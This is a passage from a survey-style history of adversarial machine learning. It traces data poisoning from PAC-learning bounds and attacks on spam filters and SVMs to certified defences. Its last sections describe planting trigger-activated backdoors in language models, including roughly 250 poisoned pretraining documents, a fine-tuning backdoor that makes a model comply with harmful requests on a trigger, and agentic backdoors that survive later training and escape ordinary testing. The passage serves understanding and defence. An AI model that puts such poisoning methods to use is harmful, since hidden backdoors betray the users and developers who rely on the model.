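By 2006 there were enough different attacks to need a classification. Marco Barreno, Blaine Nelson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed one that year in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* and expanded it in 2010 in *The Security of Machine Learning*. *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field by Biggio and Roli (2017), gives the categories in the following form.

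| Category | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Influence | *causative* if the attacker can change the training data, *exploratory* if he can change only the inputs to a trained model |
| Security violation | *integrity* if harmful inputs get through while the system otherwise works, *availability* if the system stops working for its legitimate users, *privacy* if the attacker extracts confidential information |
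| Specificity | *targeted* if he wants errors on particular inputs, *indiscriminate* if any errors will do |

Kearns and Li's adversary is causative, and he is indiscriminate because he wins by raising the average error. Dalvi's spammer makes an exploratory attack on integrity, while a worm author who uses optional strings makes a causative one. The early theory had no separate category for targeted attacks, and it allowed errors confined to a kind of instance with probability below ε.

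Most researchers now say "poisoning" for causative attacks and "evasion" for exploratory attacks that change an input to get a wrong answer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses both terms in its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which is nonbinding guidance. It defines poisoning as an attack during training. In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the training data and inserts or modifies examples. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the model itself. Evasion happens after training, when the attacker makes a minimal change to an input so that the model classifies it as the attacker wants. NIST also applies the term poisoning to attacks on language models.

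The idea of a minimal change fits altered photographs better than spam. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that an attacker should change as little as possible. A spammer who can add 20 words has no reason to stop at the three that just get his email past the filter's threshold, because the extra words make it more likely to get through if the real filter differs from the one he imagined.

### Poisoning a spam filter and a support vector machine

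Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested a causative attack on SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). SpamBayes learns from mail that users have sorted. The attacker sends emails full of words that also occur in legitimate mail. Users correctly mark these emails as spam, so the filter learns to associate ordinary words with spam and blocks legitimate messages. The researchers concluded that an attacker who supplied 1 per cent of the training messages could make the filter useless. A targeted version of the attack blocked a particular email the victim was expecting.

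This attacker controls the instances but not the labels, and can supply only examples of spam. He is weaker than Kearns and Li's adversary, who could also have put false examples among the legitimate mail. One per cent was still enough, because SpamBayes has no defence against emails that contain far more ordinary words than real spam does.

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) computed the most damaging false example to give a support vector machine. A *support vector machine* looks for the linear separator with the widest margin between two classes, while keeping the hinge loss on the training examples low. A function called a kernel lets it learn curved boundaries too. They showed that its solution usually changes smoothly as one training example moves, so an attacker can calculate how to adjust a false example to make the resulting classifier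 err more often.

Biggio and colleagues ran their main experiment on small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The classifier learned to tell two digits apart, such as 7 and 1, from 100 training images, to which they added a single false one.

| | Test error |
|---|---|
| No false example | 2–5% |
| One computed false example | 15–20% |

These figures come from individual runs chosen as illustrations. Over many runs, the error rose steadily as more false examples were added, although the results varied a lot because the training sets were so small. Each attack started from a real image with the wrong label, and the computed example did much more damage than this simple labelling mistake.

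One false example in 101 is an error rate of about 1 per cent. At that rate, Kearns and Li's adversary can force an error of only about 1 per cent on the best possible learner with unlimited data. The support vector machine's error rose by at least ten percentage points. Some of the difference is due to the small sample, since 100 images are too few to determine a classifier with 784 pixels as inputs. The rest presumably comes from the hinge loss, which is sensitive to badly placed examples, a problem that Awasthi and colleagues dealt with a year later.

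Biggio and colleagues point out that their attacker chooses the label of his example, which real attackers often cannot do. A spammer can send any email he likes, but the recipient decides whether to label it spam.

### Old assumptions and new methods

Like the adversary of the 1980s, the new attackers control a limited part of the data and are studied for the worst they can do. Biggio and colleagues let their attacker see the whole training set, which they concede is generally unrealistic but defend as a "worst-case analysis". In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), a longer account of the same attack, the attacker again leaves the test data unchanged, as in Kearns and Li's model.

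Kearns and Li also said exactly what their adversary knows. Biggio and Roli ask for the same precision and list four things an attacker may know: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. An attacker who knows all four is in one respect stronger than Kearns and Li's adversary, who cannot foresee the genuine examples still to come. In that respect he is closer to the adversary in the nasty noise model. An attacker who lacks some of this knowledge can often collect similar data, train a substitute model and attack that.

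These similarities do not show that security researchers took the assumptions from learning theory. Cryptographers had long designed systems assuming that the opponent knows the method, and anyone with a background in computer security would already have been used to assuming this.

Dalvi's model introduced costs for the adversary. Kearns and Li limit the share of examples their adversary controls, but he can change those examples however he likes at no cost. Dalvi's spammer can alter every spam email, but only while the gain exceeds the cost. A limit based on cost is often more natural, because nothing restricts the number of emails a spammer can send.

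The larger change was from proofs to measurements. The limit of ε/(1 + ε) holds for every learner, but it does not show how much damage a particular program will suffer. The attack on the support vector machine measured that damage for one program and one kind of data. Security researchers could also test software that people used, such as SpamBayes, although the digit experiments and Lowd and Meek's work on filters used laboratory versions.

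A failed attack is much weaker evidence of security than a proof, because a better attack might succeed. Biggio and Roli describe a detector for malicious PDF files that Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov published in 2013. The strongest evasion strategy the pair could think of worked on only 0.025 per cent of malicious files, and they suggested that the detector's curved decision boundary protected it. But their strategy was suited to straight boundaries. Biggio, Laskov, Šrndić and others soon worked out an attack for curved ones, and in 2014 Šrndić and Laskov used it to show that such detectors were vulnerable. The guarantees for Valiant's counting procedure, by contrast, cover attacks that nobody has thought of, provided that the error rate stays within the limit.

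### Who cited the early theory

The claim that learning theorists anticipated research on data poisoning combines three claims: that they studied the problem first, that later researchers knew their work, and that later researchers used it. Reference lists help test the last two, so the table shows whether each work cites Valiant's 1985 paper or Kearns and Li.

| Work | References | Cites either? | Closest reference |
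|---|---|---|---|
| Dalvi and colleagues, 2004 | 28 | no | a tutorial by Kearns on game theory |
| Lowd and Meek, 2005 | 7 | no | Valiant's 1984 paper and Angluin's 1988 paper on queries |
| Newsome and colleagues, 2006 | 25 | no | two papers by Littlestone on Winnow |
| Biggio and colleagues, 2012 | 21 | no | *The Security of Machine Learning* |
| Biggio and Roli, 2017 | 125 | no | *The Security of Machine Learning* |

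*The Security of Machine Learning* cites Kearns and Li. Barreno and colleagues describe Kearns and Li's work as an extension of PAC learning to an attacker who controls a fraction of the training examples, and they report the limit of ε/(1 + ε). They add that not every learning system fits the PAC model. Blaine Nelson co-wrote the paper, so he knew of the result by 2010 at the latest. Two years later he co-wrote the paper on support vector machines, which does not mention it. A missing citation is therefore poor evidence that someone didn't know the theory.

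Theorists studied poisoning about twenty years before the researchers who attacked working systems. They did not anticipate evasion, which their model rules out. Some later researchers knew the theory. Lowd and Meek explain that their problem differs from PAC learning in that the attacker need not learn the whole filter, no distribution generates the instances, and success depends on cost.

There is much less evidence that the attacks built on the theory of malicious errors. Dalvi's attacks are based on game theory and cost-sensitive learning, and the attack on support vector machines is based on a method for updating a trained classifier when a new example arrives. Lowd and Meek do build on learning theory, but on the part about queries.

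*Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries* (Venkataraman, Blum and Song, 2008) is the clearest case of direct use. It adapted results from learning theory to systems that generate worm signatures, such as Polygraph. Earlier researchers had broken these systems one at a time. According to its slides, the paper gives lower bounds on how quickly any such algorithm can arrive at a correct signature when an adversary interferes. The theory reached security research here through a collaboration between the two fields. Dawn Song had worked on the earlier attacks, and Avrim Blum was a learning theorist who had studied learning with random label noise.

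### Two starting dates

Biggio and Roli date adversarial machine learning to the work of Dalvi and colleagues in 2004. Many neural network researchers traced it instead to 2014, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that tiny changes to an image can make a network misclassify it. Biggio and Roli object that these newcomers were rediscovering things security researchers already knew, such as the use of substitute models. They define the field as the security of learning systems against people who want to defeat them, which excludes Kearns and Li's faulty teachers and broken equipment.

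Learning theorists tend to define the subject by its mathematics, which covers deliberate errors whether or not Valiant or Kearns and Li had them in mind. That is why *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* could count their papers as work on poisoning. Diochnos distinguishes noise from poisoning but still places learning from noisy data within adversarial learning, as a perhaps simpler approach to it.

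The year 2004 is a good starting date for evasion but not for poisoning, because Dalvi and colleagues assume clean training data. Biggio and Roli date the earliest poisoning attacks to between 2006 and 2010. These include the attacks on worm detectors and SpamBayes, and one in which Benjamin Rubinstein and colleagues misled a network traffic monitor by adding junk traffic while it was learning. The mathematical problem of poisoning dates from 1985, but Biggio and Roli omit it from their history, although they criticise other researchers for overlooking the work on spam.

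## What the early bounds say about data poisoning today

In Kearns and Li's model, the adversary can corrupt only examples selected at random, and succeeds only by raising the learner's average error. Someone who poisons a training set today may be able to choose which examples to corrupt, and often wants to cause one particular mistake. The number of documents they plant may also be fixed, however much other data the learner collects. This last case drew attention in 2025, when an experiment found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in language models of very different sizes.

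### Nasty noise

The usual model of an adversary who picks his targets is *nasty noise*, which Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (1999) introduced in *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise*. The journal version by Bshouty and colleagues (2002) sets out the steps:

1. The adversary draws the m examples the learner has asked for from the true distribution, as in the PAC model.
2. He looks at all of them, knowing the target, the distribution and the learning algorithm.
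3. He removes some examples of his choice and puts the same number of arbitrary examples in their place.
4. The learner receives the resulting m examples.

The number of examples the adversary may replace is random, with the same distribution as the number of heads in m tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability η. In a large sample, this number is close to ηm.

Kearns and Li wrote that their results would also cover an adversary who may modify a fixed fraction of the sample. This was too optimistic for at least one result, the method of repeated runs. Blanc and colleagues point out that nobody had extended it to nasty noise, in which the adversary chooses which examples to corrupt, before their own work.

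Under nasty noise, no learner that gives each instance a fixed label can guarantee an error below 2η, about twice the lower bound under malicious errors. The bound comes from the same attack on a rare kind of animal that defeats minimising disagreements. Suppose vipers make up 10 per cent of animals and two possible targets disagree only about them. An adversary with an error rate of 5 per cent can mislabel half the vipers, making both labels equally common whichever target is correct. A learner that guesses wrong then misclassifies every viper, which gives it an error of 10 per cent, or 2η.

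A malicious adversary with the same error rate would fail here. In a sample of 1,000 animals, he controls about 50 examples. The other 950 include about 95 correctly labelled vipers, which would outnumber the mislabelled ones even if he used all 50 of his examples to add mislabelled vipers. The nasty adversary does better because each of his changes removes a correct label as well as adding a wrong one.

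With enough data, minimising disagreements can bring a hypothesis's error as close as desired to 2η, where η is the error rate in the training data. A hypothesis that randomises its predictions can do better. Blanc showed that the lowest error it can guarantee is 1.5η if the learner must work for any distribution, and η if the learner knows the distribution. When η is 5 per cent, the three figures are 10, 7.5 and 5 per cent.

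Knowing the distribution presumably helps because the adversary can delete examples. A learner that knows how common vipers are can detect that half of them are missing. A trustworthy supply of unlabelled instances is enough for this, but Blanc's method needs somewhat more of them than labelled examples, and nobody has found an efficient version yet. If the adversary can change labels but not delete or invent instances, a learner can reach η without knowing the distribution.

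### How much the choice of examples adds

Blanc and colleagues convert guarantees against malicious errors into guarantees against nasty noise, which limits how much the adversary gains from nasty noise when the learner must cope with any distribution. An error of ε under malicious errors becomes about ε(1 − η) + η under nasty noise. Their proof deals separately with the adversary's ability to remove examples and his ability to see the whole sample.

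Suppose he removes half the vipers. The remaining animals look like a clean sample from a country where vipers are half as common, and a learner that works for every distribution also works for that country. The real country differs from the imaginary one in at most a fraction η of its animals, and this difference accounts for the extra η in the error.

The learner can make the adversary's view of the sample almost useless by requesting a much larger sample and training on a random part of it, because the adversary sees the whole sample but cannot know which part the learner will use. Guy Blanc and Gregory Valiant proved in 2025 that this works for statistical tasks in general.

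Learners usually raise their probability of success by running several times on separate batches of data and testing the results on a reserved batch. Blanc and colleagues show that this method can fail under nasty noise because the adversary can coordinate changes across the batches, so they had to design a more delicate replacement.

The argument about the imaginary country breaks down if the learner is built for one known distribution, since it then has no reason to do well anywhere else. This is how Blanc and colleagues could make the gap between the two adversaries as large as they liked. Their construction relies on one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) and hides a secret codeword in the labels:

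- Some instances each have one bit of the codeword as their label. A malicious adversary can only add a copy with the opposite label. The learner then sees both labels and knows that this bit is unreliable.
- A nasty adversary can replace the label and leave no trace. The codewords consist mostly of zeros, so with a few changes he can turn every 1 into a 0. The learner receives the same string of zeros whatever the codeword was.
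- The labels of all other instances depend on the codeword through a function whose output looks random. Without the codeword, no efficient learner can predict them with even 51 per cent accuracy.

The learner in this construction succeeds against malicious errors because it uses contradictions in the data, which many algorithms ignore. A majority vote, for example, does not change if someone adds the same instance twice, once with each label. Against such an algorithm, a malicious adversary can cancel a genuine example with a contradictory one and then add a false example, so two of his turns have the same effect as one nasty replacement. Blanc and colleagues proved that if an efficient algorithm of this kind tolerates malicious errors at a rate of 4 per cent, they can convert it into one that tolerates nasty noise at any rate below 2 per cent. They also proved that this factor of two is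 unavoidable, again assuming that one-way functions exist. They leave open whether the gap is ever larger than that for a natural concept class.

### Noise and poisoning

Diochnos uses the word "poisoning" only for an adversary who has a budget and chooses which examples to corrupt. By this definition, Kearns and Li studied noise, because their adversary can change only examples selected at random, but nasty noise is a form of poisoning despite its name.

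An example with 100 attributes and equally likely instances shows how the adversary's attack on symmetric functions works. About 8.0 per cent of instances have exactly 50 of the attributes and about 2.2 per cent have exactly 58, or 10.2 per cent together. A learner that minimises disagreements predicts the majority label among instances with the same number of attributes. If the adversary flips slightly more than half of the labels in each of these two groups, he changes about 5.1 per cent of the sample, and the learner is wrong about both groups.

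If chance had picked the 5.1 per cent for him, the learner would succeed with enough data, by Sloan's theorem.

Every instance is rare in this example, so Blanc's method of setting each doubtful label by a coin toss could roughly halve the damage. The hypothesis would no longer be a symmetric function, but the PAC model allows that.

The adversary that best matches a real attacker depends on how the data reach the learner. Malicious errors are a fairly good description of an attacker who puts new pages on the web, since he can't remove other people's. If he instead edits existing encyclopedia articles, he replaces genuine text with his own, which is closer to nasty noise.

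### Attacks on a single prediction

A bound on the average error does not protect rare inputs such as the midget lions. From 2021, several groups of theorists studied a stricter measure, the share of instances on which an adversary can cause a mistake if he corrupts the training data already knowing which instance the learner will have to classify.

Suppose that ten rare species each make up 1 per cent of animals, and that any combination of them may be dangerous. The adversary can change the labels of 0.6 per cent of the sample, which is enough to outvote the correct labels for one species but not for two. If he has to act before he knows which animal the learner will have to classify, he can target only one species, and the learner misclassifies 1 per cent of animals. If he knows the animal in advance, he can target its species whenever it is one of the ten, so he can cause errors on 10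 per cent of animals with the same limit on label changes.

In 2022 Steve Hanneke, Amin Karbasi, Mohammad Mahmoody, Idan Mehalel and Shay Moran proved that this happens in general. For a class of VC dimension d, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is of order dη against a targeted adversary, and of order η against one who wants only to raise the average error. A targeted attack is therefore much more effective than an untargeted one when d is large.

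Ji Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody had shown a year earlier that every PAC-learnable class remains learnable if the adversary's budget grows more slowly than the sample, but that an adversary whose budget is a constant share of the sample can push the error towards 100 per cent on some problems.

Targeted attacks are also possible when every label is correct, as attacks on Polygraph had already shown. Suppose the correct rule accepts every number from 50 upwards, and a learner has seen 40 rejected and 60 accepted. It puts its cut-off halfway between them, at 50. If an attacker adds the number 50, correctly labelled "accept", the learner moves its cut-off to 45 and wrongly accepts 47.

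In this example, only numbers between 40 and 60 are open to attack, and more genuine data will narrow that range. The problem is far worse in many dimensions, because the boundary can tilt in many directions. In 2021 Avrim Blum, Hanneke, Jian Qian and Han Shao proved that linear separators cannot be learned robustly against attacks of this kind if genuine examples may lie arbitrarily close to the boundary. If there is a margin between the genuine examples and the boundary, robust learning is possible, but the number of examples needed is exponential in the dimension. They also showed that if the attacker can add at most t examples, the sample needs to grow only about in proportion to t.

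### Certified defences

In 2017 Jacob Steinhardt, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang tried to calculate the worst that any attack could do to a given data set, rather than only testing defences against known attacks. Their defender removes outliers and then trains a classifier on the rest. They treated the attack as a repeated game between an attacker who adds examples and a learner who responds, and used a bound on the learner's regret to calculate a limit on the damage.

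Their limits are approximate and depend on the data set being large and on unusual genuine examples having little influence on the classifier. The method also produces an attack, which often does nearly as much damage as the calculated limit allows. The possible damage was small on two image data sets, but on a collection of film reviews, adding 3 per cent of poison raised the error from 12 to 23 per cent. The year after, the same three researchers published attacks that got past several common ways of removing outliers. One raised a spam filter's error from 3 to 24 per cent, again with 3 per cent of poison.

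Those limits concern average error, so they offer little protection against a targeted attack. In 2021, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi published a defence that certifies individual predictions. It splits the training set into separate parts, trains a classifier on each, and takes a vote. An added example goes into only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 70 of 100 classifiers vote "dog" and 30 vote "cat", 19 added examples can at worst change the vote to 51 against 49, so the prediction is still "dog".

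Brodley and Friedl's filters also relied on votes, but all their classifiers could learn from the same false examples. Training each classifier on a separate part of the data gives a guarantee, but it leaves each one with very little data. On images of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the predictions against more than 500 added images, about 0.8 per cent of the training set. On small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, which are harder to classify, they could do so against only nine, or about 0.02 per cent.

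Their certificate guarantees that the poison does not change the prediction, but the prediction may still be wrong. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, by Maria-Florina Balcan and colleagues, describes certificates that a prediction is correct as long as the adversary has stayed within a given budget. The idea is close to the search procedure of Rivest and colleagues, which discards a candidate only when more answers contradict it than there can be lies.

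Suppose every rule in the class that labels vipers harmless contradicts at least 40 training examples. The target rule contradicts only corrupted examples, so if at most 39 examples are corrupted, it must label vipers dangerous. The learner can therefore predict "dangerous" and certify that prediction against up to 39 corruptions. For an animal that rarely appears in the training data, the certificate will be much weaker, and the learner may be unable to give one at all.

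This works even if the adversary knows the animal in advance. But the reasoning requires a known class that contains the target, and nobody can name such a class for a language model.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

A *language model* learns to continue text by predicting the next *token*, a word or part of a word. In the first and longest stage of training, called *pretraining*, it learns from a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web. An attacker who gets documents into this collection can try to plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a certain trigger.

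Earlier experiments had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 per cent, which for a large model means an implausible amount of poisoned text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested a fixed number of documents instead. They trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter (an adjustable number in the model), and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight set-ups, they planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the data. They repeated every combination three times, training 72 models in all.

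Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack succeeds if the model writes gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues tested this with 300 prompts and counted a success when perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The table shows the share of the training data that 250 poisoned documents made up.

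| Parameters | Training tokens | Share from 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. The largest model had seen over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text made no visible difference. With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed.

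Souly and colleagues tested this pattern with other behaviours and at other stages of training. They resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples between 0.1 and 5 per cent, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the share. In a separate experiment they poisoned *fine-tuning*, a shorter stage that adapts a trained model, so that the model would comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. Using 100,000 clean examples instead of 1,000 hardly reduced the success of a given number of poisoned ones.

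The behaviours that Souly and colleagues tested are easy to teach. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, describes them as "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues do not know whether more complex behaviours would need more poisoned documents.

An attacker could feasibly plant that many. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27 per cent of one widely used training collection. That is more than a thousand times the poisoned share of the largest model's training data here.

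### Why a fixed number can be enough

This result is consistent with Kearns and Li, who tie the damage to the *fraction* of corrupted examples. When that fraction is 0.00016 per cent, their theorem lets an adversary force the best possible learner to err on only about one input in 600,000. They average the error over genuine inputs, which almost never contain the trigger, so a model that writes gibberish after every trigger but is otherwise perfect has an average error of practically zero.

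Kearns and Li remark that a hypothesis may "ignore" examples that are extremely unlikely to appear in training. But an attacker who has planted a backdoor types the trigger himself once the model is in use, so later inputs no longer follow the training distribution. A backdoor attack therefore combines poisoning with something close to evasion.

The same counting that gives the limit also suggests when a fixed number of documents is enough. To mislead a learner that follows the majority, the adversary has to outnumber the genuine evidence about the inputs he cares about. Compare a made-up string with an ordinary phrase that occurs in one document out of a million:

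| Documents in the training set | Genuine documents with the made-up string | Genuine documents with the ordinary phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0 | 10 |
| 100 million | 0 | 100 |
| 1 billion | 0 | 1,000 |

An attacker who targets an ordinary phrase has to counteract the clean documents that contain it. Their number grows with the data set, so the relevant quantity is the fraction of the data that is poisoned. A made-up string appears in no clean documents, so the poisoned documents are the model's only evidence about it, however large the data set is. Even with perfect data, PAC theory gives no guarantee about a string that never occurs.

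This argument shows that the result is compatible with the theory, but nobody could have derived the number 250 from the theory. A learner that memorises every document would need only one poisoned document. Clean text could also have diluted the poison, since a real model does not treat the trigger as a separate case with its own tally. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model has to adjust its parameters on poisoned data a certain number of times. In their experiments, the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them came in the same *batch*, the group of examples that the model processes before each adjustment. That fits their guess, but they did not test it further.

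Gao and colleagues proved that learning is possible under targeted attacks even if the adversary's budget grows slowly with the sample. This also seems to conflict with the attack that used 250 documents, a budget that does not grow with the sample. However, the instance their adversary knows comes from the genuine distribution, and the adversary can't invent one with a trigger in it.

The bound of order dη would not help in any case. The VC dimension d of a neural network is usually at least of the order of its number of parameters. With 13 billion parameters and a poison rate η of 0.00016 per cent, dη is about 20,000, and a bound on the error is useless once it exceeds 1.

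A vote among separately trained models, as in Levine and Feizi's defence, could in principle withstand 250 added documents, but it would need at least 501 models that would all agree without those documents. Splitting the 260 billion tokens equally would give each model about 520 million, enough to train 26 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. That is less than a twentieth of the size of the smallest model in the experiment.

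### Average damage still depends on the fraction

If the count matters only because the trigger is so rare, damage to ordinary text should still depend on the share of poison. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this. They trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether part of the text was corrupted, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The corrupted shares were larger than in experiments with backdoors. If ε now stands for the share of corrupted text, the relative increase in perplexity was close to

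C·εᵃ,

where C and a vary with the size of the model and the length of training, and a is not a whole number.

The fractional exponent was unexpected. If the training objective responds smoothly to the poison, a small poisoned share ε of the training data moves the model's parameters by an amount proportional to ε. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of that movement. The exponent should therefore be 2, so that a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage.

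Halder and colleagues' explanation is that much of what a model learns comes from rare, extreme examples. A learner that caps the influence of such examples loses some of this information, but a higher cap lets the poison do more harm. Huber's estimator involves the same compromise. In a simplified regression problem, the best cap gives exponents that need not be whole numbers. For one assumed frequency of extreme examples, the exponent is 2/3 if the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the data, and 3/2 if data are plentiful. A hundredfold cut in the poison would reduce the damage about 22-fold in the first case and 1,000-fold in the second. They offer the link from this problem to real language models only as a hypothesis.

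Under any of these laws, a fixed number of documents does less average damage to a given model as its data set grows. To make a model worse overall, an attacker still has to control a share of the data, as the early theory assumed.

### What later training does to a backdoor

Before releasing a pretrained model, developers train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which might remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether theirs would survive this, but they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the switch to German. How fast it weakened depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data, and they could not explain why.

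*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) follows poisoned models through three later stages of training, in which the model imitates sample answers, then learns from comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally learns from rewards. The backdoor makes the model produce a planted output, including in tasks that use a computer's command line. The poison rate was 0.1 per cent, about 600 times the rate for Souly and colleagues' largest model. The table shows how often the backdoor worked in one of the tests, where the trigger was a rare string at a random position and the poisoned documents described the behaviour instead of demonstrating it.

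| Parameters | After pretraining | After sample answers | After comparisons | After rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 3.1% | 2.0% | 3.4% | 1.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 0.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 4.8% |
| 4 billion | 1.1% | 16.2% | 16.4% | 12.5% |

In the two larger models, further training made the backdoor work more often, but the results varied widely, from 3.9 to 26.0 per cent for the largest model after the first of the later stages. In the two smaller models, documents that demonstrated the behaviour had almost no effect in this test. Models trained without poison never produced the planted output.

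Ordinary testing would probably miss such a backdoor. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models were as capable as the clean ones, and after the later training they produced the planted output in at most 0.06 per cent of samples.

Today's defender has one advantage over the learner in Kearns and Li's model, where the adversary can react to each step of the computation. Someone who plants documents on the web has to choose them before training begins, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. Souly and colleagues give this as one reason to publish their results. But filtering the data is unlikely to be enough. They cite 2025 work by Wassim Bouaziz and colleagues, who taught a model secret responses to particular prompts without including those prompts or responses in its training text.
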